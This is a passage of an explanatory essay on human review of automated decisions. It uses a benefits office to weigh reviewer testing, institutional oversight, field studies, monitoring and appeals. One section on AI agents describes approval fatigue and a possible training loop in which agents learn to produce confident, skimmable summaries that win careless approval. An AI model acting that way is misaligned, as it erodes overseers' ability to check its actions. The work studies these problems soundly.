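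Some participants saw how the algorithm worked, including which areas it had counted. They followed it less, but their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. Others learned the true number after each round, and their guesses improved. Participants who got both the explanation and the true number did no better than those who got neither. According to Walter, people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

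But among participants who got neither aid, the algorithm's estimate was still better than their own in 14 of the 16 rounds, so ignoring it would usually have hurt them. Another 302 people got both aids and saw images that suited the algorithm alternating with images that didn't. They followed the algorithm more closely on the images that suited it. People can learn when to trust a system if they find out the right answers, which a reviewer at the benefits office rarely does. The experiment supports giving reviewers feedback more than it supports any particular legal test, but it also shows why an office shouldn't assume that explaining the software will make its reviewers effective.

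Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the difficulties of compulsory testing. Testing takes money and expertise, results from one workplace may not hold in another, and for requirements such as fairness there may be no agreed right answer. The alternative is a checklist, but an office could truthfully tick "staff know about automation bias" and still catch no errors. Without concrete standards, organisations can also justify almost any arrangement after the fact. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. However, an office that fills in its own checklist may seldom decide that it needs testing.

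How much the test adds to the cost of review depends mainly on the size of the office. If building each planted claim takes two hours, the basic test, including its rechecks and audit, takes about 450 hours, or €18,000 at €40 an hour. Ten reviewers handle about 100,000 claims a year and cost €700,000, so an annual test would add less than 3%. For an office with one reviewer, it would add about a quarter. Small offices that use the same software would do better to share a set of planted claims and pool their results.

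## What to do when review falls short

Suppose the benefits office runs its test and finds that reviewers catch 40% of the wrong refusals, but they would need to catch 57% to break even. The office could stop using review to justify the software, improve the review, let the software decide alone, or look for mistakes across thousands of decisions at once. It can combine these, and the best mix depends on why the review failed and how good the software is.

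### Giving up review as the justification

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that governments should stop relying on reviewers to make algorithms safe. Green examined 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most of the evidence suggests they can't.

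An agency can get around a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing. Reviewers with discretion have real power, but they often use it badly. Police in London believed about three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system as were correct. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Documents that ask for meaningful input don't define it, but they suggest that reviewers need authority to override, an understanding of the system and attention to all the relevant evidence. Most reviewers already have that authority. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

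Green thinks ineffective review also does harm, because it makes a bad system easier to defend. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no purpose if it can't change any. If the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it could have barred its use in sentencing until the tool improved.

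Oversight can also shift blame onto the people with the least control. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators and said the technology had not failed, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines at the time blamed human error, and operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps. But their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers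 had ignored earlier trouble with the filters where the accident began.

The benefits reviewer is in a similar position. Her name is on the refusal, but her manager set her caseload at forty files and the supplier designed a screen that already shows "refuse". Once a test has shown that reviewers miss 60% of the errors, it would be unfair to discipline one of them for a single miss. This doesn't excuse a reviewer who never opens a file, and Green accepts that operators should keep some accountability.

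Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which requires an agency to make its case before it adopts a system. In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies the system and any human role in it. Some uses should fail immediately. Critics of predictive policing, for example, think it would be unjust even if it were accurate. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the system can be trusted:

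| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | Mainly or only people, with the system where research shows it helps | Only people |
| **More trustworthy system** | Mainly or only the system | Mainly or only people, with the system where research shows it helps |

An agency that plans to combine people and software has to show by experiment that the combination works, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body then reviews the agency's report and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

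The benefits office has already bought its software, but it could use the same process to decide whether to keep it. It would publish the 40% catch rate, and the managers and the supplier would have to defend the system without pointing to the reviewers.

Institutions make mistakes too. Their approval depends on the report they are given, and the Robodebt proposal went to Australia's Cabinet without the legal advice against it. The people who write such a report usually want the system, and confirmation bias can affect them as much as it affects a reviewer. The process would also delay good systems, and a private bank has no city council to approve its system. Still, Green's central demand is reasonable: an office shouldn't cite its reviewers as a reason to trust its software unless it can show that they catch errors.

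### Repairing the review

People sometimes catch a system's errors, and the best-documented case comes from child protection. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores each call about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a fault made some database queries return zero when they should have found records, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen.

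When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

The results were weaker for scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged call. They overrode 43% of the flags that were caused only by the fault, but they also overrode 34% of all flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no such clear pattern for inflated scores below the flagged range. The most encouraging result therefore concerns scores that were too low, but a wrongful refusal at the benefits office results from a risk score that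 is too high.

The study was also retrospective, most of the score errors were small, and a corrected score doesn't necessarily indicate the right decision. But it examined real decisions by trained staff, who clearly did not just follow the score they were shown.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could still open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Both conditions matter for the benefits office, where the employer records are out of date and reviewers can find the mistake only in the letter. To repair its review, the office should give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the software's data.

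More recent field evidence is also encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, but they shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, without simply following the score.

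Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because an algorithm-only group was legally and practically impossible. The trial randomised access to the score, not the presence of a reviewer. It shows that a score can help people make a decision, which is a different task from approving one that software has proposed.

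The benefits office could instead have its reviewers discuss the doubtful claims in small teams. They would start from the facts, with the score as one item among several and no pre-filled answer. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from discussion, because every team discussed its cases. A team of five would also cost five times as much per file as one reviewer, so the office could afford this only for a small share of claims.

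Experts can also use facts that the software doesn't have. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used an early-warning system to support students. The advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did in each. About two thirds of their interventions were of types that they plausibly targeted using information the algorithm lacked, such as money troubles or career plans. The statistical test can rule out this kind of expertise but can't prove it. Eleven institutions tried the advising programme, and only Georgia State saw significant benefits for students, so a review that works in one office may not work in another.

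The office might also choose its reviewers more carefully. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study in which some of 62 judges did better than the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out relevant signals in their additional information. An office could give the doubtful claims to reviewers with a similar record. It would first need to plant enough errors to identify them, and that took about 200 per person at the airport.

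### Keeping reviewers able to do the job

A review process that has been fixed can fail again as reviewers lose practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does it better than people, then asks those same people to supervise the machine. Supervising is harder than doing the task and gives people less practice at the task, so they are poorly prepared to step in when the machine fails.

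In the Allegheny study, the staff had made decisions for years without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The benefits office will face the same question once the last reviewer who worked without the score has left.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask users for permission along the way. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking each step for safety. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

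These approvals can also affect the agent's training. If its developers treat approval as a sign of success, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but have not measured it.

They propose six kinds of support:

| Kind of support | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Users record their own view first, or say what evidence would change their mind |
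| Better-chosen decisions | The agent acts alone within set limits and presents related actions together for review |
| Monitoring of the oversight | Planted errors, audits, and checks on whether people ask for more evidence when the stakes rise |
| Training | Regular work without AI, and practice at noticing one's own fading attention |
| Workload | Compulsory breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
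| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no targets for volume |

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Explanations only help people who still have the attention to read them, and logs don't make a long shift less tiring, which weakens the view held by others that improving both will be enough.

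This is a position paper, and nobody has tested the six kinds of support together. Forced deliberation had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers closely is a form of workplace surveillance. Much of the evidence they cite for their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is about people who use AI to do their work, so the effect of supervising AI is less certain.

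Having reviewers practice without the system is the support most directly aimed at loss of skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, compares it to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. If the benefits office hid the recommendation for four of each reviewer's forty daily files, and a full reading took 20 minutes instead of ten and a half, this would add 38 minutes to each reviewer's day. The office could also use these files as its random sample of blind reviews, so the same work would provide both practice and measurement.

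### Letting the software decide

Removing the reviewer makes most sense when the software is very accurate. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewers in the earlier example increased the number of errors from 100 to 357. Even if a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment, the office would do less harm by sending out the refusals unreviewed. Green criticizes automated decisions but also thinks that a trustworthy system should mainly decide alone when a decision needs little discretion, and that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

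Two people with identical files should get the same answer. Software treats their files the same way, but reviewers differ from each other and may be influenced by the previous case. Reviewers may also step in at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

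Software is also consistent in its mistakes, and fixed rules work badly for cases that nobody foresaw. The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that there will always be some claims like this, although a reviewer who doesn't read the whole file won't recognise them either.

Other objections do not concern accuracy. People tend to find being judged by an algorithm dehumanising, according to research that Green cites, and the philosopher Reuben Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. A legal article, also called *Better together*, argues that keeping people involved is a political choice, which a society might still make even if machines could do all the oversight. European law gives people a right to contest many automated decisions before a human, so the office would need staff to hear those challenges anyway.

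These are good arguments for involving a person, but they don't support the review the office has now. The woman whose shifts were cut never speaks to her reviewer, who may spend ten minutes on her file. This doesn't seem to respect her dignity more than a letter from a computer would. If the office phoned every flagged claimant for ten minutes before refusing a claim, 10,000 calls would take about 1,667 hours and cost €67,000, slightly less than the present review. The woman could then explain for herself that her shifts were cut. None of the studies above tested such calls, and some claimants would not answer or would struggle to explain, so the office should try them on a random sample first.

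### Looking across all the decisions

Some mistakes are almost impossible to spot in a single file. Suppose a payroll firm starts sending its data late, and in one month the software wrongly flags 40 people whose employers use that firm. Ten reviewers would see about four of these claims each, among some 800 files. A weekly count of flags by payroll firm would make the problem obvious. The Allegheny fault was similar, because a zero in one family's file could mean the family had no record.

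Monitoring also helps the office repair past mistakes. A reviewer who spots an error in one file helps only that claimant, but once the office knows that late payroll data caused wrong refusals, it can search its records for everyone affected and pay them, including people who never appealed.

Discrimination is especially hard to see case by case, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found in the experiment mentioned earlier. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

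Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behavior as algorithm aversion.

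The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans on average. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. An office could miss this discrimination if it saw its staff reject the software's advice nearly half the time and concluded that they were thinking for themselves. Each choice of a man over a woman could also look reasonable, because the candidates differed in age, education, income and interview score as well.

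Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring outcomes and overrides, because the professionals in their study also overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The Commission's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Monitoring reveals a sudden change more easily than a mistake that has been there from the start. Robodebt averaged people's incomes from the beginning, so a chart of monthly debts might not have shown anything unusual. Someone also has to choose the right comparison, and few offices would think of counting flags by payroll firm. The office may not record nationality or disability, and a difference between groups can have a legitimate cause. Monitoring will also miss one-off mistakes, which a careful reviewer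 can catch.

Audits find mistakes that leave no pattern in the totals, because the auditor reads whole files. They are poor at finding rare problems, though. If a fault affects 20 of 10,000 refusals, a random sample of 500 will contain one affected refusal on average and has a 36% chance of containing none.

Appeals can bring in facts that aren't in any file, because the claimant supplies them. But appeals help only the people who make them, and those people have already gone without the money.

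The office could drop the review and spend its budget on helping people appeal, but at a 5% error rate this help would have to be very effective to match the review. Suppose an appeal repairs only half the harm of a wrong refusal, because it comes months late. Using the earlier costs, the present review is worth €315,000 per 10,000 claims before staff time. If 10% of the 300 people it misses appeal and win, that adds €45,000. Without the review, 240 of the 500 people wrongly refused, or 48%, would have to appeal and win to match this total. At a 1% error rate, the office would do better without the review even if nobody appealed.

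Appeals also reveal faults only if someone with the power to change the system reads the results. The Australian government lost Robodebt appeals for years without changing its practice.
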